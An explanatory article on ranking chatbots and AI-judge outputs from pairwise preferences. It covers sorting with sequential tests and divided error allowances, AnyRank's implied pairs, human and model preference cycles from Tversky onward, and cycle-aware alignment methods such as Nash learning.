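The chance that at least one test is wrong is at most the sum of the tests' error allowances. Merge sort needs at most 213 comparisons for 46 models, so a total allowance of 5% would leave 0.023% for each test. The evidence in each test would then have to reach 4,260 instead of 20, which takes about 2.8 times as many answers.

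Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce this cost by dividing the allowance unequally. For models $i$ and $j$, the allowance is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \min\left\{\bar\alpha,\ \frac{1}{G_{ij}\,(\xi\Delta_{ij} + \zeta)}\right\}$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is the estimated growth of the evidence per answer, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the two models' win rates against each other, and $\bar\alpha$ is a cap. The constants $\xi$ and $\zeta$ keep the allowances within two limits, one on their sum and one on their sum weighted by $\Delta_{ij}$. Close pairs get larger allowances because they need more answers and getting them wrong does less harm.

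For example, suppose one pair has a win rate of 55%, another has 75%, and the total allowance is 10%. Splitting the allowance equally requires about 621 answers on average. If the only constraint is the limit on the sum, the formula gives 9.6% to the close pair and 0.4% to the easy one. The easy pair then needs 43 answers instead of 23, but the close pair needs 467 instead of 598, for a total of 510.

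If the allowances for all the pairs the sort might request add up to at most $\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the method returns the ranking the sort would produce if every comparison were correct. The proof doesn't use transitivity, and it doesn't show that this ranking is good.

### Rankings from 7 to 22% of the answers

The experiments replayed existing preferences between chatbot responses to rank 46 models from LMArena, 19 from PPE and 17 from UltraFeedback. The preferences in LMArena and PPE come from humans, and those in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. Agreement is the share of preferences that match the ranking, calculated for each pair of models and then averaged over all pairs. Random rankings score 50%. The upper limit in the table is the score for siding with the majority on every pair, which may be impossible for a single ranking.

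| Method | LMArena, agreement | Answers used | PPE, agreement | Answers used | UltraFeedback, agreement | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Ranking | 59.8% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 51.8% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Quicksort, 5% per test | 61.9% | 15.0% | 58.4% | 29.7% | 74.9% | 11.5% |
| Merge sort, 5% per test | 60.8% | 14.4% | 59.2% | 28.1% | 75.0% | 12.2% |
| Quicksort, divided allowance | 61.0% | 9.7% | 59.3% | 21.8% | 74.7% | 6.8% |
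| Merge sort, divided allowance | 60.1% | 9.7% | 58.3% | 21.7% | 74.5% | 7.6% |
| Bradley–Terry, all answers | 62.6% | 100% | 59.8% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Upper limit | 63.7% | 100% | 60.8% | 100% | 75.2% | 100% |

Active Ranking is an earlier method that estimates each model's win rate against all the others. It used far more answers than the sorts and agreed less well with the data.

Much of the saving comes from sorting itself. Merge sort compares at most 21% of the pairs for 46 models, 37% for 19 and 40% for 17. If every pair had the same number of answers, sorting would cut the total number of answers to at most these percentages, even without stopping early. Stopping early then roughly halved the remaining number on LMArena and reduced it to about a fifth on UltraFeedback.

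Even when the average allowance stayed the same, the unequal allowances reduced the number of answers by about 13% on LMArena and 40% on UltraFeedback, but made almost no difference on PPE.

The rankings were slightly worse than those from all the data. On LMArena, quicksort with divided allowances scored 1.6 points below the Bradley–Terry ranking, which was only 12.6 points above chance. The evaluation also lacks an important baseline, because the team fitted the Bradley–Terry model only to the full datasets, never to a random tenth of the answers or to the answers that the sort had collected. Maystre and Grossglauser's results suggest that fitting it to the sort's answers could give a better ranking with no further data collection.

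The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover these results either. A merge sort of 46 models makes about 200 comparisons, so allowances of 5% each add up to about 1,000%, which is meaningless as a limit on the chance of an error. In the version with divided allowances, a single test's allowance could be as high as 99%, and at that level one answer can be enough to end the test.

PPE may have too little data. With about 78 answers per pair, a test at the 5% level usually finishes only if the better model wins at least 64% of the time. The paper doesn't say which model the test returns if the answers run out first. In the separate experiments on single pairs, the guided test picked the wrong model for 14% of pairs on PPE and 8% on LMArena. Both error rates are above 5%, possibly because some tests ran out of answers.

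Even with every available answer, an ordinary significance test could identify the better model in only 22 of the 45 pairs among the ten top PPE models. The sort still had to order the two models in each of the other 23 pairs.

SERPANT, another method based on e-processes, leaves such pairs undecided. It tests all pairs in parallel and reports only those with enough evidence. It settled no pairs on LMArena, 0.6% on PPE and 37% on UltraFeedback when given the same number of answers as quicksort with divided allowances. Quicksort ordered every pair but inferred most of those orders without testing them.

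### Implied pairs with an error guarantee

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) shows when a method can add implied pairs without weakening its guarantee. It ranks robot policies, the programs that control a robot, by their average score on real tasks. It limits the chance of any false claim in the whole ranking, usually to 10%, and leaves policies unranked relative to each other when the evidence is too weak.

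AnyRank also divides the allowance among pairs, but once a pair is settled, it gives that pair's share to the others. With three policies and a total of 10%, each of the three pairs might start with 3.3%. After one pair is settled, the other two get 5% each, and after the second is settled, the last gets the full 10%. This is safe because the limit applies to the chance of making at least one false claim. If a settled claim is true, it used none of the allowance, and if it is false, the ranking already counts as a failure.

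If AnyRank has established that A beats B and that B beats C, it can add that A beats C, even if the direct evidence on A and C is weak. When both original claims are true, A's true average is above B's and B's is above C's, so A's must be above C's. The added claim can therefore be false only if at least one of the original claims is also false, so adding it doesn't change the chance that the ranking contains an error.

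The number of errors can still rise. In one case, a single wrong answer during binary insertion put 41 pairs in the wrong order. Under AnyRank's guarantee, a ranking with 41 false claims counts the same as a ranking with one.

The result for implied pairs requires that the policies have a true order, which average scores always provide, and that the original tests stay within their error limit. For AnyRank's tests to do so, the trials must be independent and come from the same mix of tasks, and the developer must fix the rules for dividing the error allowance before collecting data. Badithela and colleagues also assume that no two policies have exactly the same average. Handling exact ties would require halving the error allowance.

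In one test with four policies, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as a method that never reuses its allowance. The advantage was often smaller. In simulations with 20 policies and up to 500 trials each, AnyRank used only 2% fewer trials, though it settled 182 of the 190 pairs and the other method settled 175. With seven real policies and 5,106 trials, it could place only the two worst. Bradley–Terry fits to the preferences from the same benchmark gave complete rankings, but their order changed as more data arrived.

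AnyRank doesn't need a sorting algorithm to choose its trials, because each trial gives a policy a score that the system can compare with every other policy's scores, whereas a preference between two chatbots covers only that pair.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies similar reasoning to leaderboards that score models on test items. It also assumes that the models have a true order, so a cycle among its declared results means at least one of them is wrong.

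### When win rates have no true order

For preferences between language models, a cycle need not be a mistake. A win rate is an average over prompts and users, and averages can form a cycle even when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose one person judges three models on three kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | A, B, C |
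| Writing | 30% | B, C, A |
| Maths | 30% | C, A, B |

The person's preferences are transitive on every prompt, but the overall results form a cycle. A beats B 70% of the time (on coding and maths), B beats C 70% of the time (on coding and writing), and C beats A 60% of the time (on writing and maths). A majority vote can produce the same cycle if the rows are instead groups of users who always rank the models in these orders.

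AnyRank's argument fails here. A beats B and B beats C, but the implied claim that A beats C is false, even though no test gave a wrong result.

Quicksort still returns a ranking, but the ranking depends on which model it compares the others with. It returns A, B, C if that model is B; C, A, B if it is A; and B, C, A if it is C. Each ranking has one pair in the wrong order, the pair that quicksort inferred instead of comparing. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 60% of the answers on average, and the other two agree with 53%. Collecting more answers makes each comparison more certain but doesn't help quicksort choose the best of the three rankings. All three satisfy the Google method's guarantee, which is only that the method returns a ranking that an error-free sort would return.

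Ranking by average score avoids cycles but doesn't measure how often one policy beats another. Badithela and colleagues describe a policy that scores 1 on 70% of tasks and 0 on the rest, and another that always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The second has the higher average, 0.85 versus 0.7, but the first wins 70% of direct comparisons.

Larger collections of responses can contain more cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each labeller's ranking is drawn at random, with all orders equally likely, the chance of a cycle in the majority preferences approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real preferences are much less random.

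Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many cycles in the majority preferences on LMArena and PPE, and fewer on UltraFeedback. Some are probably noise, especially on PPE, where many of the majorities are too small to be reliable. The cycles also reduced a ranking's overall agreement with the answers only slightly. On LMArena, the Bradley–Terry ranking's agreement was 1.1 points below the upper limit, so no other ranking could improve on it by more than that.

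## When preferences form cycles: Tversky's gambles and AI judges

The cycles on LMArena are visible because its users have compared the models in many pairs. A sort skips most pairs, and it returns a ranking even when the person's preferences form a cycle.

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and binary insertion compares the third item first with the better of the two already in the list. If A and B arrive first, A ranks above B, C then beats A, and the ranking is C, A, B. If B and C arrive first, B ranks above C, A then beats B, and the ranking is A, B, C. Both sorts finish after two questions. The item that arrives last always ranks first and, as with quicksort, the pair whose order the system inferred is in the wrong order.

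A sort can't detect cycles or mistakes because it skips every comparison whose result follows from earlier answers by transitivity. The answers it collects therefore always fit some ranking, even if the person chose each one by tossing a coin.

### Counting cycles

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out how to count the circular triads, or cycles of three items, in a full set of comparisons. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* explains that every longer cycle contains a circular triad, so counting triads is enough to detect any cycle. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either answer about A and C completes a cycle of three.

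In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with $a$ wins is therefore the top item in $a(a-1)/2$ triples, and the number of circular triads among $n$ items is

$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{a_i}{2}$$

When five items are compared in every possible pair and win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times, they form ten triples. In eight of these, one item beats the other two, so the remaining two triples are circular. Three items have eight possible sets of answers, and two of those are circular, so coin tosses would make a quarter of all triples circular on average. For ten items, that is 30 of the 120 triples, and no set of answers can produce more than 40.

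Counting circular triads requires an answer for every pair, which sorting avoids. The count also misses some mistakes. If all the other answers agree with a true ranking, one wrong answer about items $k$ places apart creates $k-1$ circular triads. Reversing two neighbours therefore creates none, because the answers still form a consistent ranking.

A developer can check for cycles with fewer questions by sorting the items and then asking about a random sample of the pairs whose order the sort implied. Sorting 100 items takes at most 573 answers and leaves at least 4,377 implied pairs. If the person contradicts ten out of 100 sampled pairs, the contradiction rate among all implied pairs is probably within about 6 percentage points of 10%. If they contradict none, it is probably below 3%. Sampling 100 pairs adds about 17% to the number of answers. However, two randomly chosen items are on average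 about 34 places apart, so a developer who suspects cycles among similar items should sample more pairs that are only a few places apart.

Each contradiction completes a cycle with earlier answers. If the cycle is long, comparing two items on opposite sides of it leaves a cycle about half as long. Three such comparisons are enough to reduce a cycle of nine items to a circular triad.

The person may have made a mistake, so the next step is to repeat the questions. Cycles caused by random error tend to disappear with more data. In *Game Arena* (2026), where language models play games against one another, the full results for Werewolf contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games from them contained two on average. Repeating each question in one triad ten times takes 30 answers, which is practical for a few suspicious triads but not for a whole collection.

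### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky used repeated questions to look for cycles that would not disappear. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he asked people to choose between these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
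| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a shaded part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles therefore looked almost equally likely to win, and Tversky expected people to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so he expected people to choose e, the likelier winner. Someone who chooses this way prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It resembles Luce's coffee example, except that people who can't notice a difference in the chances decide by the prize instead of declaring a tie.

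Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight whose first answers leaned towards the predicted pattern. Each of them then judged every pair of gambles 20 times, and for most of them, the choices they made most often formed the predicted cycle. Because he designed the gambles to produce cycles and selected participants who leaned towards them, the experiment can't show how common cycles are in everyday preferences.

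It does show how badly a sort could misrank such a person's preferences. Suppose someone reverses their preference only between a and e, and the sort uses the same midpoint rule as in the LiRE example. If the gambles arrive in alphabetical order, binary insertion takes eight questions and returns a, b, c, d, e. If they arrive in the order a, e, b, c, d, it takes six questions and returns b, c, d, e, a. Gamble a drops from first place to last, although the person prefers it to three of the other four.

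Researchers disputed Tversky's statistics for decades. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to his analysis not allowing each participant to have a different true preference order. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985, only one of the eight participants still violated transitivity significantly.

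### Consistent preferences that change

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). A person could have transitive preferences at every moment but switch between rankings over time. Suppose someone spends a third of the time with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. They choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and they choose B over C and C over A just as often. Their majority choices form a cycle even though every ranking they hold is transitive.

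This explanation has limits, which makes it testable. Whenever a ranking places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C. The choice rates must therefore satisfy

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

for every three options. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with brain damage, notes that with up to five options this condition is also sufficient. In a cycle with three equal rates, it allows rates of up to two-thirds. If the person made each of the three choices 75% of the time, changing between rankings couldn't explain the cycle.

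Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and found that many supposed violations were consistent with transitive preferences. In their own experiment, 18 people each judged every pair within three sets of five gambles 20 times. One set was an updated version of Tversky's. Preferences that changed but stayed transitive could explain nearly all the results.

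However, with only twenty answers per pair, the test can miss real cycles. If the true rate is 75% for each pair in a cycle of three, the rates add up to 2.25, which exceeds the condition's limit of 2 by only about one and a half standard errors. The test also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but people may remember their earlier choices.

Critics pointed out that choice rates can also hide cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half. They choose each option in any pair 50% of the time, which satisfies the condition even though their preferences are never transitive.

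Later evidence is mixed. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed, including those by Birnbaum and Gutierrez and by Regenwetter and colleagues. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individual data sets with predictable violations of weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires only that someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C also usually chooses A over C. People whose preferences change can violate it too, as the example with three rankings shows, so this result doesn't show whether anyone's preferences are cyclic at a single moment.

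*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites an earlier review that found little evidence against weak stochastic transitivity but plenty against the strong version. This is fairly reassuring for sorting, because a preference inferred by transitivity usually matches the person's majority choice, although the person may make that choice less consistently than strong stochastic transitivity predicts.

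But if majority choices form a cycle, a sort can infer the wrong preference even when the person's preferences were transitive at each moment. The person with three rankings may choose A over B on Monday and B over C on Tuesday. The sort then infers that they prefer A to C, although they choose C over A two times out of three. The inference is safe only if both answers came from the same ranking, which is more likely in one short session.

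### Three voters

If three people each hold one of those rankings permanently, their majority choices form the same cycle, as with the user groups in the leaderboard example. Ramon Llull described this problem in his thirteenth-century work on church elections, and the Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

If three voters rank three options at random, their majority preferences form a cycle only 1 time in 18, but the chance grows with the number of options.

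*Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models by treating six measures, including accuracy, speed and output length, as voters. It found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a knowledge test. A subject counted if any three of the measures produced at least one cycle among any three models, so the figure doesn't mean that most comparisons were cyclic. But it does show that cycles arise easily when a developer combines several qualities by majority vote.

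One solution is to fit a Bradley–Terry model to a single voter's answers, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this wastes the data from everyone else. A precaution that wastes less data is to infer implied pairs only from answers by the same voter, then pool the results. Each voter's ranking remains correct, and the disagreement remains visible in the pooled data. Combining one voter's A over B with another's B over C can create an implied pair, A over C, that most voters reject.

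### Removing cycles from AI judges' answers

Having a language model judge every pair is inexpensive, so researchers can find cycles in its preferences directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had models compare every pair among four responses to the same prompt. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle in 5.0% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%.

Liu and colleagues treat these cycles mainly as random error. Their method scores each response by its wins minus its losses and ranks the responses with a simple procedure based on these scores. It then deletes every judgement that contradicts the ranking and calculates new scores from the rest. The new scores are used as rewards to train another language model.

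On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a model trained this way scored 52.9%, compared with 51.6% for one trained on ordinary win rates. In a second setting the scores were 52.5% and 51.9%. With five training runs per method and standard deviations of about one point, both gains could be due to chance.

The theory behind the method assumes that the responses have a true ranking and that each judgement is wrong independently with the same probability. Under those assumptions, every cycle must contain an error, so the theory can't show that real cycles are errors. In the supporting simulations, 85% of the deleted judgements were wrong, but the simulations also assumed a true ranking and created every cycle by adding wrong judgements to it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could delete valid preferences if the cycles are genuine.

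Their figures also suggest that random error is only a small part of the problem. Under their noise model, an error rate of about 2.3% would produce cycles in 6.7% of groups of four, the rate they found for their main judge, Qwen3-32B. But that judge disagreed with the human label on 14% of the pairs with a known answer. If all those disagreements were independent random errors like these, about a third of the groups would contain a cycle. Deleting cycles therefore can't correct most of the judge's mistakes, which must either follow a consistent pattern, such as a preference for long answers, or involve close pairs, where an error rarely creates a cycle.

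For the same reason, a low cycle rate does not show that a judge is good. A judge that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle. Among four prompts Liu and colleagues tried, the one with the fewest cycles (2.3%) was also the least accurate, partly because it led to more ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate but produced more cycles.

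Repeating questions tests the noise explanation better. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models about every pair among 50 items. They repeated each question using four prompts and both presentation orders, then measured how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity. For comparison, they simulated answers from a single ranking with random noise. The models' departures were larger than the simulated ones for every model and task, even with the prompt and order held fixed.

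The average excess departure varied widely. It was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. A departure from strong stochastic transitivity isn't necessarily a cycle, but some examples were. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

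Chawla and colleagues explain such results by proposing that the model uses several transitive rankings at different times, much as Regenwetter and colleagues explain human choices. Using several rankings predicted choices on unseen pairs better than using a single ranking for the moral dilemmas and a task about radioactive half-lives, but made little difference for jokes and city populations.

The factual tasks show that a cycle can be an error without being random. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use three rankings of 50 US cities by population, one placing Denver 41st and two placing it third. Cities have a true order by population, so any cycle is a mistake. But asking the model again would reproduce the same mixture of rankings, and a majority vote would not necessarily give the right answer.

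### The missing figures for people

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often individual human labellers produce cycles when they compare chatbot responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The cycles that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reported on LMArena were in majority preferences, not those of individual users.

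*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers but tested only AI judges for cycles. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. Jahan and colleagues excluded triples in which the first two choices made a cycle impossible. If the rates are shares of the remaining triples, random choices would violate transitivity 50% of the time, whereas in groups of four without ties they would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time.

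Most of the human data in that collection couldn't have contained cycles, because comparisons based on a single score are always transitive. The data came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counted as preferred if it had a higher score than an earlier one.

Data cleaning can also hide cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* says that human preferences are often intransitive, but its developers kept only pairs whose original label agreed with a trusted reward model and at least one other automatic check. A reward model also relies on a single score, which cannot produce cycles, so the filter removes genuine cycles along with mistakes.

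Measuring the human rate would be inexpensive. If each labeller judged all three pairs in a triple, 300 triples would take 900 answers, enough to estimate a rate of 5% to within about 2.5 percentage points. At the prices the Skywork project paid, this would cost between $90 and $630. Asking about the cyclic triples again would then help to separate mistakes from stable preferences.

### Sorting inconsistent answers

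A developer who suspects cycles but still needs a ranking can limit ranking errors by using quicksort with randomly chosen splitting items. Ailon and Mohri used this method in *Preference-Based Learning to Rank* to turn a classifier's pairwise predictions into a ranking. They proved that the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs is at most twice the number the classifier gets wrong, even if its predictions form cycles.

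The same reasoning applies to a person whose answers are fixed. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, but the person wrongly prefers C to A. Quicksort returns the true order if it splits around B, but puts two pairs in the wrong order if it splits around A or C. The average over the three possible splits is 4/3 wrong pairs, below the limit of two.

In a longer list, one wrong answer about two items $k$ places apart puts $k$ pairs in the wrong order if quicksort compares those two items. It does so with probability $2/(k+1)$, so the average number of pairs put in the wrong order is $2k/(k+1)$, which is always less than two. For items 40 places apart, there is a 5% chance of 40 wrong pairs and a 95% chance of none. The guarantee therefore limits the average error over many sorts, but any single sort can still have a bad result. Ailon and Mohri also proved that no method without randomness can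 match this guarantee.

This protection takes no more comparisons than quicksort usually does, about 648 for 100 items. But the guarantee measures errors against a true ranking, so it doesn't help identify the best order when the preferences themselves are cyclic.

Probe-Rank deals with a less severe problem, in which a true ranking exists but distant items can be harder to compare than neighbours. *Active Ranking without Strong Stochastic Transitivity* (Lou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three items. The first beats the second 80% of the time and the second beats the third 80% of the time, but the first beats the third only 50.1% of the time. A sort that compares the first and third items directly would need on the order of a million answers to rank them.

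Probe-Rank instead asks a limited number of questions about every pair that could still matter, then asks more about those that remain unclear. Once it has settled the two easy pairs, it infers the third and stops. With a 5% error allowance, it asks 40 questions about each pair in the first round and 205 more about any unsettled pair in the second. It should finish this example within 735 answers.

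The number of comparisons Probe-Rank needs depends only on how hard neighbours are to compare, but its bound contains an extra factor of the number of items, $n$, because the neighbours aren't known in advance. Its bound is lower than that of the best earlier insertion method only if neighbours are more than about $\sqrt{n}$ times as easy to tell apart as the hardest pairs. For 100 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires win rates of at least 60% between neighbours if the hardest pairs are at 51%.

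Probe-Rank still requires weak stochastic transitivity, so it doesn't cover cycles. Lou and colleagues cite Tversky's gambles as one reason to drop the stronger condition. But if e beats a more than half the time, the preferences form a cycle and there is no true ranking. Probe-Rank would still return a ranking, because it skips pairs whose order is implied by earlier comparisons.

If the comparisons already exist, *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) gives another method that assumes only the weak condition. According to the paper, counting wins can give the wrong order when only that condition holds. An item that beats every rival 51% of the time belongs at the top, but it will have fewer wins than an item that loses narrowly to it and beats everything else easily.

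### Changing what the ranking means

When preferences are truly cyclic, the developer has to decide what the ranking should measure. Average win rates always provide an order, and *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) gives a method for estimating them without assuming transitivity. However, separating items with average win rates of 50% and 52% takes roughly 4,800 answers about each, and the order depends on which other items are in the collection.

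Sometimes only the best item matters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* notes that one response may beat all the others even if those others form cycles. With 64 responses and reliable answers, a knockout tournament finds a candidate in 63 comparisons. Comparing the candidate with the 57 responses it hasn't met shows whether it beats everything. This takes 120 comparisons in total, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. If the candidate loses any of the 57 extra comparisons, the preferences must contain a cycle.

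A developer can also leave part of the ranking undecided. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes cases where groups of items have a clear order even though the items within a group do not. A list that places A, B and C together above D loses less information than one that puts them in an arbitrary order.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) discusses a technique that measures how much of the data a ranking can explain by splitting comparisons into a ranking part and a cyclic part. In the earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. A's win rate against B is 20 points above 50%. The ranking part explains about 3 of these points and the cycle explains the other 17. The technique requires answers for all three pairs, so a sort can't supply the data.

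### Learning without a single score

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those three pairs with equal weight ranks A first, B second and C third. It predicts that A beats C about 57% of the time, although C wins 60% of their comparisons. Collecting more comparisons of A and C would give that pair more weight and could change the ranking.

Nash Learning from Human Feedback avoids this by learning a preference model that predicts, for any two responses, how often people prefer one to the other. It then looks for a mixture of responses that no other response beats on average. In the example, the mixture is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, so B appears least often even though the Bradley–Terry model ranks it second. The practical method also keeps the mixture close to the original language model, which would change these shares. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) takes a similar approach from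 voting theory, where such a mixture is called a maximal lottery.

A developer who trains a model that allows cycles can no longer rely on implied pairs. Adding A over C because A beat B and B beat C would train the model to assume transitivity, which it was meant to avoid. Without that assumption, 100 items have 4,950 separate preference rates to estimate, while a Bradley–Terry model has only 99 score differences. A neural network can generalise between similar responses, so it doesn't need answers for every pair, but it still needs direct answers wherever cycles might occur.

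Using the finished model takes more computation too. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the number of evaluations early pairwise models need grows with the square of the number of responses. Ranking 16 responses would take 120 pairwise evaluations, compared with 16 evaluations for a reward model.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strong the cycles are. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) compared Nash learning with a method that repeatedly moves from one response to another that people tend to prefer. They proved that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, both methods give nearly the same result as training on a single reward, and that most of the remaining difference appears by the second step. A developer could therefore measure the cycles on a small sample of complete triples before paying for the direct comparisons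 these methods need.
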